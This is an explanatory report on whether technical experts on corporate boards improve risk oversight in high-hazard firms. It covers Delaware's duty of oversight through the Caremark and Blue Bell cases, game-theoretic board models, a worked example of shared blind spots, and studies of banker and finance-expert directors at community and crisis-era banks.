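# Technical experts on governing boards and their record in high-hazard science firms

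## What does a governing board decide about risk, and where can a technical expert sit?

A governing board has legal authority over an organisation, including the power to appoint and remove its chief executive. In a large company, most board members work part-time, meet a handful of times a year and have made their careers elsewhere, often in finance, law or general management. Some firms do work that can injure or kill people outside the firm, such as running a reactor, building aircraft or testing a new drug. People have long debated whether these firms' boards should include members who understand the work.

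A technical expert is someone whose main professional experience is in the science, engineering or core trade that creates the firm's risks. An expert director is a technical expert with a voting seat on the board. Researchers have studied expert directors in banks, hospitals and drug companies. Nuclear utilities have relied on panels of outside specialists for decades, and the companies that train the most capable AI models have more recently begun to set up their own technical oversight.

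### What the board decides

A board makes a small number of large decisions. In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation* (1996), William Allen, then the senior judge of Delaware's business court, listed the acts that need a board's own authorisation: mergers, changes in capital structure, fundamental changes in the business, and the appointment and pay of the chief executive. In practice boards also approve strategy and big commitments, such as a new plant or a late-stage drug trial, and decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, a bank's board might cap what its traders can lose in a day, and a utility's board might approve the conditions under which managers must shut a reactor down.

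Almost everything else happens below the board, and Allen argued that decisions by junior staff can still ruin a company. The firm in his case had about 7,000 employees in ninety branches.

A board's strongest power is deciding who serves as chief executive. In *DSM HoldCo v. Demoulas* (2026), a dispute inside a family-owned supermarket business, the Delaware Court of Chancery backed three directors who had removed the chief executive partly for his longstanding resistance to board oversight. Judges rarely second-guess such decisions. According to the law firm Akin's note *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule*, this deference requires directors to act in good faith and with a rational business purpose.

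A board's weak point is information, because it mostly learns about its company from the managers it is supposed to supervise. They write the papers, choose the slides and decide which test results the board sees. Directors vary greatly in how hard they push against this. Couchoux (2024), in *Why do some organizations' boards fail?*, interviewed directors of Canadian public companies and found that they had no rule for how long to prepare for a meeting. Some spent a few hours and others spent days.

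### The seats open to an expert

A technical expert can sit on the board as an executive director, who also works for the firm, for instance as chief scientist, or as an independent director, who is not an employee and has no material financial tie to the firm beyond director's pay. Either may join a board committee, a small group of directors that handles one subject, such as audit or safety. An expert can also attend board meetings as an observer, without a vote, usually under a contract with an investor. Outside the board, an expert can join a scientific advisory board, a panel of outside scientists who advise a company and have no legal authority over it, or an outside review panel, which inspects and reports. The best-developed example of a review panel is the nuclear review board, a group of experienced nuclear specialists, largely from outside the plant, who report on the plant's safety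 to senior management or the board.

The table gives the usual arrangement for a company. Charters and contracts vary it, and in many non-profits the directors choose their own successors.

| Seat | What the person sees | Reports to | Who can remove them | Vote and stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive director | Board papers, plus daily knowledge of their own department | The chief executive as an employee; shareholders as a director | Shareholders can take the seat; the chief executive or board can take the job | One vote; can often halt work in their own department |
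| Independent director | Board papers, management's presentations, and company records on request | Shareholders | Shareholders | One vote; no power to stop anything alone |
| Committee member or chair | Fuller reports on one subject, and often direct access to safety staff and auditors | The full board | The board can change the committee; shareholders can take the seat | A vote in committee and on the board; the committee has stop authority only if the board grants it |
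| Non-voting observer | Most board papers and meetings, except sessions the company closes | The investor or other party who chose them | That party; the contract may also set an end date | Neither |
| Scientific advisory board member | The data and questions that management brings | The head of research, the chief executive or sometimes the board | Usually management | Neither |
| Outside review panel member | Site records, staff interviews and work in progress, during visits | Senior management or the board | Whoever commissioned the panel | No vote; normally recommends and cannot halt |

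Stop authority is the formal power to delay or forbid an activity, such as a reactor restart or the release of an AI model. A board exercises it by majority vote and can delegate it. In 2024, OpenAI's board gave its safety committee the power to delay model releases. A lone expert director who loses the vote has weaker options: asking for more evidence, insisting that the minutes record a dissent, or resigning.

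The removal column probably deserves more attention than it gets. The experts closest to the hazard, the panel member who walks through the plant and the chief scientist who runs the laboratory, usually judge the work of managers who can remove them. An independent director is harder for the chief executive to remove but sees less of the plant. That protection disappears if one founder controls most of the shareholder votes, because the founder can then replace any director who objects.

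A committee seat does not guarantee that anyone uses a director's expertise. Boards generally assign directors to committees by résumé, but Couchoux met directors who felt their committee's subject was beyond them despite their credentials, and who let others lead.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware is the legal home of two-thirds of the Fortune 500, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026), so its courts do much to determine the duties of American directors. Delaware law gives directors a duty of oversight, which requires them to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to them and to act on the warnings they receive.

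The modern form of the duty dates from Allen's 1996 opinion. Caremark, a health care company, had paid doctors who sent it patients. It pleaded guilty to mail fraud and paid out about $250 million in all, and shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf to get the money back. But in 1963 the Delaware Supreme Court had held that directors with no cause for suspicion need not run a "corporate system of espionage" against their own staff. Allen read that ruling narrowly. He reasoned that a board cannot supervise without timely and accurate information, so directors must try in good faith to make sure a reporting system exists. They decide how detailed it should be.

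He then set a very high standard for liability, requiring a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight to show the bad faith that a claim needs. He thought the case against Caremark's directors extremely weak because they had a compliance committee, an internal audit plan and legal advice that the contracts were lawful. One of his reasons for the high standard is especially relevant to experts, since a lower one might discourage qualified people from serving on boards.

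Delaware directors have no duty to be experts, either. Allen quoted Judge Learned Hand, who had refused to hold a director liable for lacking suitable experience and wrote that "directors are not specialists like lawyers or doctors." Allen wrote that shareholders who wanted better judgment should have elected other directors. A reactor company with no engineer on its board can therefore satisfy the duty of oversight if its directors set up a channel for safety reports and paid attention to it.

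The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Under that ruling, directors breach their duty if they either fail to set up any reporting system or set one up and then consciously ignore it. For years shareholders almost always lost such cases. They lost against General Motors in 2015, even though customers had died, because the company had a system for reporting risk to its board and the complaint amounted to a claim that the system should have been better.

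*Marchand v. Barnhill* changed the odds for shareholders who sue a board. Blue Bell Creameries, a Texas ice cream company, recalled all its products in 2015 after an outbreak of listeria, a bacterium that killed three people. A shareholder sued and a lower court dismissed the suit, but Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), writing for a unanimous Delaware Supreme Court, revived it. Judges at that stage assume a complaint's factual claims are true, so what follows is the shareholder's account, drawn largely from the company's own minutes.

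Blue Bell had five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. An outside laboratory reported positive results on 20 and 24 January 2014, but the minutes of the 29 January board meeting do not mention them. In September the head of operations told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well, which was the only board-level discussion of food safety before the recall. The board did not discuss listeria when it met on 19 February 2015, days after Texas health officials had notified the company of positive samples and four days before the first recall.

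The directors answered that government inspectors visited regularly, staff had safety manuals, the company commissioned audits, and managers briefed the board on operations. Strine accepted this but held that it was irrelevant, because it all took place at the level of management. Blue Bell made one product, whose safety was "mission critical", and the board had no committee, schedule or protocol for hearing about safety. He noted that when earlier boards had won, it was usually because they could point to a relevant committee, regular reports on the risk in question, or outside monitors and consultants. So an outside review panel can help a board meet its legal duty even though nobody on the panel has a vote.

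Several directors knew the ice cream business well. W.J. Rankin had joined the company in 1981 and served as its finance chief until 2014, and the lower court found that two other directors had spent most or all of their careers there. The test results still did not reach the board. Long service also created loyalties, and the higher court doubted that Rankin could decide impartially whether to sue the chief executive, Paul Kruse, because Kruse's father had given Rankin his career. Delaware judges look beyond financial ties when they assess a director's independence, which matters for any firm that recruits its experts from among its own veterans.

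The case went to trial in February 2026. Andy Kollman, the quality control manager at the time of the outbreak, testified that Blue Bell had found possible listeria in its products in 2011 and that Kruse stopped further testing and sold the goods (Bloomberg Law, *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing*, 2026). But Kruse testified that leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports and that the board met monthly and kept detailed minutes (Bloomberg Law, *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices*, 2026). If Kollman is right, the company had a technical expert looking for the hazard, and one manager above him could stop the search. The trial closed in late March. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026), an analysis published days later, rated a win for the directors highly probable, though their testimony about the reporting system had surprised the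 court.

Since 2019 more such suits have survived the early stages, including one involving the drug company Clovis Oncology. Some have ended in large settlements, including $111 million in a case involving the drug distributor Cencora and $190 million in one involving Meta. In 2023 a Delaware judge let an oversight claim proceed against a McDonald's executive, ruling that an executive can owe the duty without a board seat. A chief scientist or head of safety may therefore owe it too. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page lists this ruling and others.

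Directors' liability under this duty is still narrow. It does not cover failed investments or wrongdoing at other companies, according to Sidley's *Caremark Claims Limited* (2026), which describes a ruling from that year. In August 2026 a judge dismissed a suit over a Boeing door plug that blew off in flight because the board had a working safety committee. Yim, Cohen and colleagues interpret the decision as a move back towards the older strictness about such claims in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*. The test is whether directors made an honest effort, so a board can pass it even if the product remains dangerous.

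The duty of oversight protects outsiders only indirectly, to the extent that harming them causes the company a loss. A shareholder who brings one of these suits does so on the company's behalf, and any money goes to the company. Strine called the shareholders' losses less consequential than the three deaths, but in such a suit the court could compensate only the losses.

### What makes a firm high-hazard

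That gap is widest in a high-hazard firm, one whose activities can cause rare, severe harm that falls largely on outsiders. The rarity of the harm, its severity and the fact that it falls largely on outsiders each weaken the signals a board normally relies on.

The first difficulty is that serious accidents are rare. Suppose a well-run plant has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident each year, and a neglected one has a one in 200 chance. Over ten years, the well-run plant has a 99 per cent chance of having no serious accident, and the neglected plant, though five times as dangerous, has a 95 per cent chance. A director who serves for a decade will most likely see no accident at either plant, and the neglected one will look like the better business because it spent less on maintenance.

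The other difficulty is that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a firm worth $2 billion causes $20 billion of damage, its owners bear at most a tenth of it, and the rest falls on victims, insurers and taxpayers. So profits are little use as a warning before an accident, and afterwards they reflect only part of the harm. Somebody has to judge the danger from the state of the plant or the data, which is the basic case for having an expert near the board who can interpret them.

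Nuclear utilities, aircraft makers and drug developers fit the definition well. Banks fit it partly, since their failures are rare, severe and spread to outsiders, but the harm is financial. Hospitals also fit it partly, since patients bear the harm, but deaths and infections are common enough to count every year. Blue Bell, an ordinary food company with one lethal failure mode, is a borderline case.

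### Three things a study can measure

Research asks whether expert directors improve outcomes, which may mean a firm's profits, its survival or the physical harm it does to others. These outcomes differed at Blue Bell. Three customers died, but the company survived, though it laid off more than a third of its workforce. Its owners lost money because a cash crisis forced the company to sell a stake to a private investor on poor terms.

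Profits are the easiest outcome to study, since listed companies publish them every quarter. Survival takes longer to observe and can be hard to interpret, because a small drug company that disappears may have gone bankrupt or been bought by a larger one at a high price. Physical harm is the hardest to study because it is so rare. Researchers often use inspection violations, recalls or near misses instead, but these depend on how hard somebody looked.

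The measures can also conflict. An expert director who persuades the board to abandon a dangerous drug may protect patients but cause the company to fail. One who knows how to get a product through its trials faster may raise profits without making patients safer. Good results on the first measure are therefore weak evidence about the third, which is the one that matters to outsiders.

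## Why might expertise help a board judge risk, and why might it mislead one?

When Blue Bell's head of operations told the directors that a sanitation audit had gone well, a microbiologist on the board could have asked which surfaces the auditors had swabbed and what the laboratory had reported since. The main argument for putting technical experts on boards is that directors who have done the work can test managers' papers with questions a retired banker would not know to ask.

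### What an expert can notice

Expertise is useful to a board partly because it helps members read reports correctly. Suppose managers tell the board that a safety valve has passed all 20 of its tests. A valve that fails one time in ten would still pass 20 tests in a row about 12 per cent of the time, so the result is less reassuring than it sounds. An engineer will see this and will also know whether the tests used the pressures the valve would meet in an accident.

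A careful generalist can question what managers present to the board, but noticing what they have left out usually takes knowledge of the field. A director who has run drug trials, for example, expects to see figures for the patients who dropped out, and asks for them if the summary has none. Experts are also better able to judge managers' answers. If a manager says that a reading is within industry norms, a generalist will probably accept the answer, while an expert may know that readings at the last plant to have an accident were also within those norms.

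Shapira and Nili (2024), in *Specialist Directors*, make a general case for putting experts on boards. The two law professors coded what American listed companies disclosed about their directors between 2016 and 2022, and interviewed people who choose directors. They argue that corporate law has concentrated on independence, but that an independent director who does not understand a subject may not know what to ask. They think experts can warn a board about a problem before it happens, and that a newcomer who had no part in a failing project may find it easier to recommend stopping it. They consider consultants a poor substitute, because consultants leave when the job ends and overconfident executives are the least likely to hire them. Shapira and Nili found their interviewees by referral, starting with one search consultant, so the interviews are better evidence of how these things can happen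 than of how often they do.

### When managers share what they know

An expert director still depends on managers for information, which managers may have reason to withhold. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, model a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive. A chief executive who tells the board more gets better advice, but the directors can also use that information against the chief executive. An independent board monitors harder, so the chief executive has more reason to keep quiet. Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders can sometimes do better with a board that is friendly to management.

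Adams and Ferreira's model concerns board independence, but expertise also affects what a chief executive will share. An expert gives better advice, which is a reason to confide in them, but is also quicker to see what the facts imply about the chief executive's own performance. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what the chief executive has to hide. A manager with a hard technical problem and a clean record gains from consulting an expert, but one who has been cutting maintenance does not, and that is when the public most needs the board to know. Separate bodies for advice and monitoring might help, and Adams and Ferreira use their model to compare single boards with two-board systems. Similarly, managers may show awkward data to a scientific advisory board because it cannot dismiss anyone, though the data may then not reach the governing board.

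Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, asked who should decide when managers know more than outside directors but want something different. In a draft of the paper, Harris and Raviv (2005) have a board choose the scale of a project, s. The best scale is a + p, where a is a number that only the managers know and p is a number that outside directors can learn if they work at it. Profit falls with the square of the board's error:

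profit = π₀ − (s − (a + p))²

Here π₀ is the profit from a perfect choice. Managers enjoy running something larger, so they would choose a + p + b, where b is their bias.

For example, suppose everyone already knows p, and a is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 12. If the managers decide, their error is always b, so their squared error is b². If the directors decide without any information about a, their best guess is 6, and their squared error averages 12. Letting the managers decide therefore gives a smaller squared error when their bias is 2 (4 rather than 12) and a larger one when it is 4 (16 rather than 12).

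The directors can also ask the managers for a. But managers who want a bigger project have a reason to exaggerate, and the directors know this, so only vague answers are believable. With a bias of 2, the managers can credibly convey only whether a is above or below 2. That reduces the directors' expected loss from 12 to 7, which is still worse than letting the managers decide. With a bias of 4, no answer is credible. In general, directors with no information of their own should leave the decision to managers if the bias b is smaller than the standard deviation of a, about 3.5 in this example.

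Harris and Raviv's model can be extended to include a director who can find out part of what the managers know. Suppose an engineer joins the board and can narrow the managers' information, a, to a range 3 wide. The directors' expected loss is then 0.75 if they decide for themselves and 4 if they trust managers with a bias of 2, so they should take the decision back. If the engineer instead spent a career at the company, knows a exactly and has a bias of 4, the board would lose 16 by following the engineer's advice. An impartial board that knew nothing about a would lose 12 by guessing. An expert's advice is worth following only if the loss from the expert's bias is smaller than the loss from the uncertainty the advice removes.

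Harris and Raviv conclude that shareholders are sometimes better off when insiders control the board, but only if the insiders' information is much more important than the outsiders'. If both are about equally important, outsiders should normally have control. Both conclusions are about profit. The outside directors in the model represent the owners, so a danger to neighbours or patients counts only if the owners pay for it. In a high-hazard firm, managers and directors may share a bias towards risks that other people bear, and the model does not include that bias.

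In the model, directors also have a reason to leave the work to someone else. Outside directors must make an effort to learn p, but once one of them succeeds, the whole board knows it. Each extra director therefore gives the others a reason to do less. On a board with one engineer, the other directors may rationally leave the engineering papers unread.

### How expertise can mislead

Directors also defer because they assume the expert knows better. Shapira and Nili call this authority bias and cite Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001 after an accounting fraud. Many of its directors were financially sophisticated, and the management professor Jeffrey Sonnenfeld thought this had encouraged the others to defer to them. Shapira and Nili also argue that adding a cybersecurity expert could make a board worse at overseeing cybersecurity, because the other directors stop educating themselves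 and asking sceptical questions.

One argument for expert directors is that a board that knows nothing about a subject will defer to somebody, and an independent expert is a better choice than the manager whose project it is. Shapira and Nili answer that directors trust a colleague more than a manager or consultant, so they may defer more. That is plausible for subjects where a diligent generalist can follow the argument, but less persuasive for a reactor or a gene therapy, where a board without an expert would be unlikely to check the managers' reasoning anyway. Shapira and Nili worry mostly about narrow specialists in subjects such as climate and diversity, whom companies appoint under outside pressure. They think Boeing's board would be much more likely to use a flight safety expert's advice.

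Long experience in one field can also mislead experts by making their thinking less flexible, an effect called cognitive entrenchment. An engineer who has worked on one type of reactor for thirty years knows how that type fails and checks for those failures quickly and well. If a new design fails differently, the engineer may mistake the early signs for a familiar, harmless fault, while a novice would be puzzled and ask about them. The next section covers interviews and failure data from community banks that bear on this effect.

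Overconfidence is also hard to correct when accidents are rare. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether a forecast was right, but an engineer who spends thirty years at the neglected plant, where the yearly risk of a serious accident is one in 200, has an 86 per cent chance of never seeing one. The engineer will probably retire believing that the plant's practices were safe, and may take that belief to a board.

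Loyalty, which the court suspected in Blue Bell's W.J. Rankin, is another form of the bias b. Loyalty to a profession is harder to detect because it doesn't show up in contracts or family ties. A surgeon may be slow to believe that surgeons are the problem, and a nuclear engineer who has heard many ill-informed critics of the industry may dismiss a well-informed one.

Directors' expertise also goes out of date. Shapira and Nili point out that board membership turns over too slowly to keep up with changing risks, and suggest training current directors and bringing in extra advisers on particular subjects. An engineer who leaves the laboratory at 55 and serves on a board until 70 will be judging work fifteen years newer than their own. This gap matters a great deal in a field whose methods change every year, though it matters little for a subject like the corrosion of steel pipes.

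Some directors whom companies list as experts are not experts. Shapira and Nili found 723 directors credited with cybersecurity expertise in the skills tables that companies published in 2022. Only 275 of them had biographies that described them as cybersecurity experts. Researchers who count experts from company disclosures may therefore be including many people who have only attended discussions of the subject.

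Even real experts may not contribute well. *Managing Difficult Directors* (Zangrillo, Keil and Pavićević, 2026) draws on interviews with more than 120 chairs and directors. On one European board, a member recruited for deep knowledge of the sector rarely spoke about it because he was reluctant to challenge a forceful chief executive. Other experts talked too much, including a lawyer who steered every discussion towards legal risk. In a high-hazard firm, talking too much may be the less serious fault, because some of the details that bore a board concern the hazard itself.

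### Judging a risk and accepting it

An expert can change a board's estimate of a risk or the amount of risk it will accept. Suppose a drug company's board will not approve a trial if it thinks the risk of death is above one in 1,000 for each volunteer. The directors, none of whom has medical training, fear that the risk is one in 500. A pharmacologist joins and shows from the laboratory data that it is nearer one in 5,000. The board now has a better estimate and approves the trial without changing its limit. Another pharmacologist might agree with the figure of one in 500 but argue that the limit is too strict when the disease kills most patients within a year. In that case the board approves the trial only because it now accepts more risk.

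Pharmacology can establish how likely a drug is to kill someone, but not what chance of death is acceptable. Directors who defer to an expert on the first question may also defer on the second without noticing that it is a different question. The expert may accept more risk than the rest of the board, or less. People who choose a dangerous trade may be comfortable with its dangers, while someone who has investigated a fatal accident may be more cautious than a director from banking. Shapira and Nili note that a veteran chief executive, a young technologist and a climate scientist will often want different things from a company. Harris and Raviv's model omits such differences because it assumes that every director is risk-neutral and cares only about the average result.

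An expert may make a board better informed or bolder, and the two changes look the same from outside because either can lead the board to approve a trial it would otherwise have refused. An increase in risk-taking after an expert joins therefore doesn't show which change occurred. The planned risk may also have led to the appointment, since a firm planning a dangerous project has a reason to recruit someone who understands it. In a survey of research on boards, Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggest treating many such findings as reflecting both how firms choose directors and what those directors then do.

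### Five experts with the same blind spot

The number of experts on a board can matter less than how alike they are. Suppose a board of five experts will stop a product if any one of them objects, and each expert misses a fatal flaw 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, so that one expert's mistake makes another's no more likely, all five will miss the flaw 0.2⁵, or 0.032 per cent, of the time, which is about one flaw in 3,000.

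Now suppose the five experts share a training that never taught them to look for certain flaws, which make up 10 per cent of the total. All five miss those. If each expert still misses 20 per cent of flaws overall, each must miss about 11 per cent of the rest, but all five will almost never miss the same one. Together they therefore miss about 10 per cent of all flaws, roughly 300 times the rate if their misses were independent, although each expert is as accurate as before.

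If one expert is then replaced by an outsider who misses 60 per cent of flaws, independently of the others, the joint miss rate falls to about 6 per cent. The outsider is by far the worst judge on the board, but catches 40 per cent of the flaws in the experts' blind spot. The rate falls this far only if the outsider speaks up. An outsider who stays silent 90 per cent of the times they would have objected stops only 4 per cent of those flaws, and the rate returns to about 9.6 per cent.

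| Board | Chance that nobody objects to the flaw |
|---|---|
| Five experts, independent errors | 0.032% |
| Four experts and an outsider, independent errors | 0.096% |
| Five experts, shared blind spot | 10% |
| Four experts with the blind spot, and an outsider who speaks up | 6% |
| Four experts with the blind spot, and an outsider who is usually silent | 9.6% |
| Four experts with the blind spot, and an expert from another field who misses 30% independently | 3% |

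The outsider is useful only because the experts share a blind spot. If the experts' errors are independent, replacing one of them with the outsider triples the miss rate, as the second row shows. But once the blind spot covers more than about one flaw in 640, the board with the outsider misses fewer. An expert from another field who does not share the blind spot does better still. To address silence on the board, Zangrillo and colleagues recommend that chairs rotate who speaks first and give every director a turn on major decisions.

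The example overstates how well boards catch risks. Boards decide by majority, so a lone objector on a board of five usually has to persuade at least two colleagues. The outsider's errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because all the directors read the same papers. If managers withhold the crucial test result in 5 per cent of cases, no mix of directors will get the miss rate much below 5 per cent.

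The example's biggest omission is false alarms. It counts only flawed products, and by that measure a coin weighted to come up "stop" 40 per cent of the time would do as well as the outsider. An outsider is better than the coin only if they object less often to sound products than to flawed ones. Suppose one product in 100 has a fatal flaw. Among 10,000 products, the five experts with the blind spot would miss 10 flawed ones and the mixed board would miss 6. If the outsider also objects to 5 per cent of the 9,900 sound products, the board stops up to 495 good products to catch four more flawed ones.

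Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a mistaken stop does. Delaying an airliner by a few weeks may be worth it to avoid a crash, but delaying an effective drug harms the patients who need it. Colleagues who have heard dozens of unfounded objections will also discount the next one.

An experiment suggests that uninformed outsiders can sometimes be useful even if they block few projects. Harris and Raviv describe work by Gillette and colleagues (2003), who gave outsiders with no information a veto over projects that informed insiders wanted to approve. In theory, the outsiders might have vetoed everything, but in the great majority of runs only good projects went ahead. However, the average project lost money, so a blanket veto was a believable threat. Harris and Raviv suspect that if the average project were good, the outsiders would approve everything and their veto would be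 useless. Most high-hazard firms are closer to this case, since most reactor restarts and most flights end safely.

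## What do studies of banks and listed companies find about expert directors?

Researchers have tested these arguments most thoroughly on banks, which publish detailed accounts, name their directors and fail often enough to study. Almandoz and Tilcsik (2016), in *When Experts Become Liabilities*, followed 1,307 American community banks (small local lenders) from 1996 to 2012 and recorded the share of each bank's directors whose main career had been in banking. The average board had ten members, and most boards had at least two bankers.

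Across the whole sample, the share of bankers on the board was not clearly related to whether a bank survived. But among banks facing high uncertainty, those with more bankers on the board failed more often. Almandoz and Tilcsik looked at three sources of uncertainty: rapid growth, lending in unusual markets where borrowers have little in common, and intense local competition. Each probably makes past experience less useful. A fast-growing bank, for example, has many new loans that haven't had time to go bad, so its recent losses look low even if its lending is careless. According to IESE's *Listen to the non-experts* (2016), a summary from Almandoz's business school, board composition made little difference to banks that kept to a steady course.

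An effect limited to some banks is easy to miss when all banks are counted together. Suppose researchers have 22,000 years of bank records, half from boards with many bankers and half from boards with few, and one bank in ten faces high uncertainty. Steady banks fail at 0.5 per cent a year whoever is on the board, while uncertain ones fail at 1 per cent with few bankers and 2 per cent with many. The boards with many bankers would have about 72 failures and the others about 61, a gap that chance alone would produce about a third of the time. Among the uncertain banks, the same gap of 11 failures comes from 22 against 11, which chance would produce less than one time in ten. Testing subgroups also makes it more likely that some pattern will appear by chance. Almandoz and Tilcsik reduced that risk by choosing the three conditions from earlier research and their own interviews.

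*Experts on corporate boards* (LSE Business Review, 2016), the two researchers' summary for general readers, gives the direction of the effect but not its size. Estimates for other causes of bank failure give some sense of scale. Federal Reserve staff (2025) estimated that an extra percentage point of capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, cut a community bank's chance of failing between 2008 and 2012 by 0.05 to 0.08 percentage points a year. Each extra percentage point of asset growth raised it by 0.004 to 0.014 points, depending on the model. So if a bank grew 30 points faster than its neighbour, its chance of failing was about 0.1 to 0.4 points a year higher.

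Almandoz and Tilcsik also interviewed 73 chief executives, directors, regulators and consultants. One chief executive thought a board with many bankers would "reach for loans a little bit more", while directors from other fields tended to be more cautious. Directors who were bankers told the researchers that almost every deal is doable. Another chief executive said directors "won't really call each other out" when everybody at the table respects each other's ego. IESE adds that experts may hide gaps in their knowledge because colleagues expect them to know the answer, and that directors from outside banking may want a fuller explanation before they approve a loan. These accounts fit cognitive entrenchment, overconfidence and deference about equally well, and the failure records don't show which of the three is the right explanation.

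Professional diversity on the board doesn't explain the result. A board of five bankers, three lawyers and two physicians is as diverse as one of two bankers, five lawyers and three physicians, but has more than twice as many banking experts. Almandoz and Tilcsik adjusted for diversity and still found that banks with many bankers on their boards failed more often when uncertainty was high.

### Finance experts in the crisis of 2007 and 2008

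After the 2008 financial crisis, many people blamed boards that did not understand what their banks were doing. Lehman Brothers, the investment bank that collapsed that year, had directors with backgrounds in theatre, broadcasting and acting, and only one who had worked in banking, according to *Boards of Banks* (Ferreira, Kirchmaier and colleagues, 2025). *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (Hau, Radach and Thum, 2024) gives the similar example of Credit Suisse, which appointed the head of the drug company Roche as its vice-chairman in 2015 and suffered a liquidity crisis in 2023. The paper recommends that bank supervisors measure and report how competent each bank's board is.

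But other banks' boards also had few financial experts. Ferreira and colleagues collected career histories for 32,054 directors at 1,589 listed banks between 2000 and 2020. At the median bank, one of seven outside directors had been a manager at a bank. When the crisis began, JPMorgan Chase, which survived it, had only two financial experts among its twelve independent directors. If both failed and surviving banks lacked experts, that lack alone cannot explain why some failed.

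Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks with more financial experts on their boards took more risk before the financial crisis and did worse during it. The working version, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covers banks with more than $1 billion in assets between 2003 and 2008. In that sample, banks with more experts among their independent directors had more volatile share prices before the crisis and better share returns in 2006. Among the larger banks, those with more such experts also held less capital before the crisis.

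Over 2007 and 2008, the average bank's shares lost 40 per cent. Shares in a bank whose proportion of experts was one standard deviation higher lost about a further 5 per cent. The difference disappeared in the full sample when Minton and colleagues allowed for each bank's property loans, deposits and mortgage-backed securities, but it remained among the larger half of the banks. In a separate test, banks with more experts did not have more property loans, which suggests that allowing for those loans did not hide an effect of expert directors encouraging them. Banks with more experts were also no more likely to receive government rescue money.

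Minton and colleagues counted directors as experts if they worked at a financial firm, held a finance job in another kind of company, taught finance, accounting, economics or business, or invested professionally. Only 12 per cent of these experts were commercial bankers, and about a third had finance jobs outside the financial industry. The chief financial officer of a supermarket chain would count as an expert in this study but not in Almandoz and Tilcsik's.

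In *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (2015), Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck found much the same pattern at 200 German cooperative banks between 2004 and 2009. In German companies, a separate supervisory board oversees the managers who run the firm. Banks with more financial expertise on the supervisory board took more risk and did not perform better. Froneberg and colleagues judged expertise by each member's profession as listed in the annual report, and suggested that the result came from overconfidence among entrepreneurs, the largest professional group. The entrepreneurs may instead have favoured easy credit because cooperative banks lend to small and medium-sized firms like theirs. Either way, the result is weak evidence about professional bankers.

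Two studies from the same years found the opposite. Hau and Thum scored the supervisory boards of Germany's 29 largest banks on 14 points in their members' biographies, and the banks with more competent boards did better in the crisis. Fernandes and Fich measured the average years of banking experience on American boards and also found that banks with more expert boards performed better. Minton and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Fernandes and Fich to differences in the banks, controls and measures of expertise used.

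Which of two boards ranks as more expert can depend on the measure used. Suppose one board has six independent directors, one with 30 years in banking and five with no background in finance. It scores 17 per cent on Minton and colleagues' measure and five years on Fernandes and Fich's. Another board, whose six independent directors include three chief financial officers from manufacturing, scores 50 per cent and zero years.

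| Study | Who counts as an expert | What went with more expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Almandoz and Tilcsik | Directors whose main career was in banking | No clear overall difference; more failures under high uncertainty |
| Minton and colleagues | Independent directors with almost any finance background | More risk before the crisis, larger losses during it |
| Froneberg and colleagues | Supervisory board members, judged by listed profession | More risk, no better performance |
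| Hau and Thum | Supervisory board members, scored on 14 biographical points | Better results in the crisis |
| Fernandes and Fich | All directors, by average years in banking | Better results in the crisis |

### Whose money the expert is protecting

Expert directors may have understood the risks and approved them because shareholders stood to gain. Consider a bank with $100 million in assets, funded by $95 million from insured depositors and $5 million from shareholders. It can keep its assets safely at $100 million, or take a gamble with an even chance of ending at $110 million or $85 million. The gamble loses $2.5 million on average. But the shareholders end up with $15 million if it succeeds and nothing if it fails, an average of $7.5 million, compared with $5 million if the bank plays safe. The deposit insurer pays $10 million when the gamble fails.

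A director who can follow this arithmetic and is loyal to shareholders has a reason to recommend the gamble, while one who can't follow it may refuse out of caution. Minton and colleagues offer this as one explanation of their results. The other is that experts accept complex investments because they find them familiar. The researchers did not test the two explanations against each other. Training might correct a director who is too comfortable with complexity, but under the first explanation the director's competence itself makes the bank more dangerous.

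Gilani, Keasey and Vallascas got a more favourable result in *Board Financial Expertise and the Capital Decisions of US Banks*, which covers 572 listed banks from 2001 to 2014, a period that extends well beyond the crisis. They estimated the ratio of capital to assets that each bank was aiming for, then measured how fast it moved back towards that target after falling below it. Banks with more financial experts among their independent directors aimed for higher ratios and returned to them faster, often by selling new shares.

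What the experts had to lose may be part of the explanation. The effect was stronger when they currently worked in finance or sat on several financial boards, so a failure could end their careers. It was also stronger where regulators were stricter. In Minton and colleagues' study, large banks with many experts had less capital going into the crisis, in years when shareholders were rewarding risk. By contrast, many of Gilani and colleagues' observations come from years when regulators were demanding more capital. Perhaps experts make a board better at whatever its incentives already favour, which would reconcile the two findings, but neither team tested this directly.

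Barry, Lepetit and colleagues (2021) found that European banks with a controlling shareholder took less risk when some directors had ties to the minority shareholders. The result depended on whether those directors had financial expertise or a reputation to protect.

### Did the experts cause the risk, or did the risk attract the experts?

All of these correlations could be selection effects, because certain kinds of firm choose certain kinds of director. For example, a bank that already plans to lend to builders may recruit a banker who knows construction. If the loans go bad and the bank fails, a researcher will see an expert on the board of a failed bank, even though the plan came before the expert. Ferreira and colleagues found that boards tended to gain banking experience as their banks grew, particularly in the earlier years of their data. This complicates Almandoz and Tilcsik's result,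 because rapid growth is one of the conditions under which they found expertise to be dangerous.

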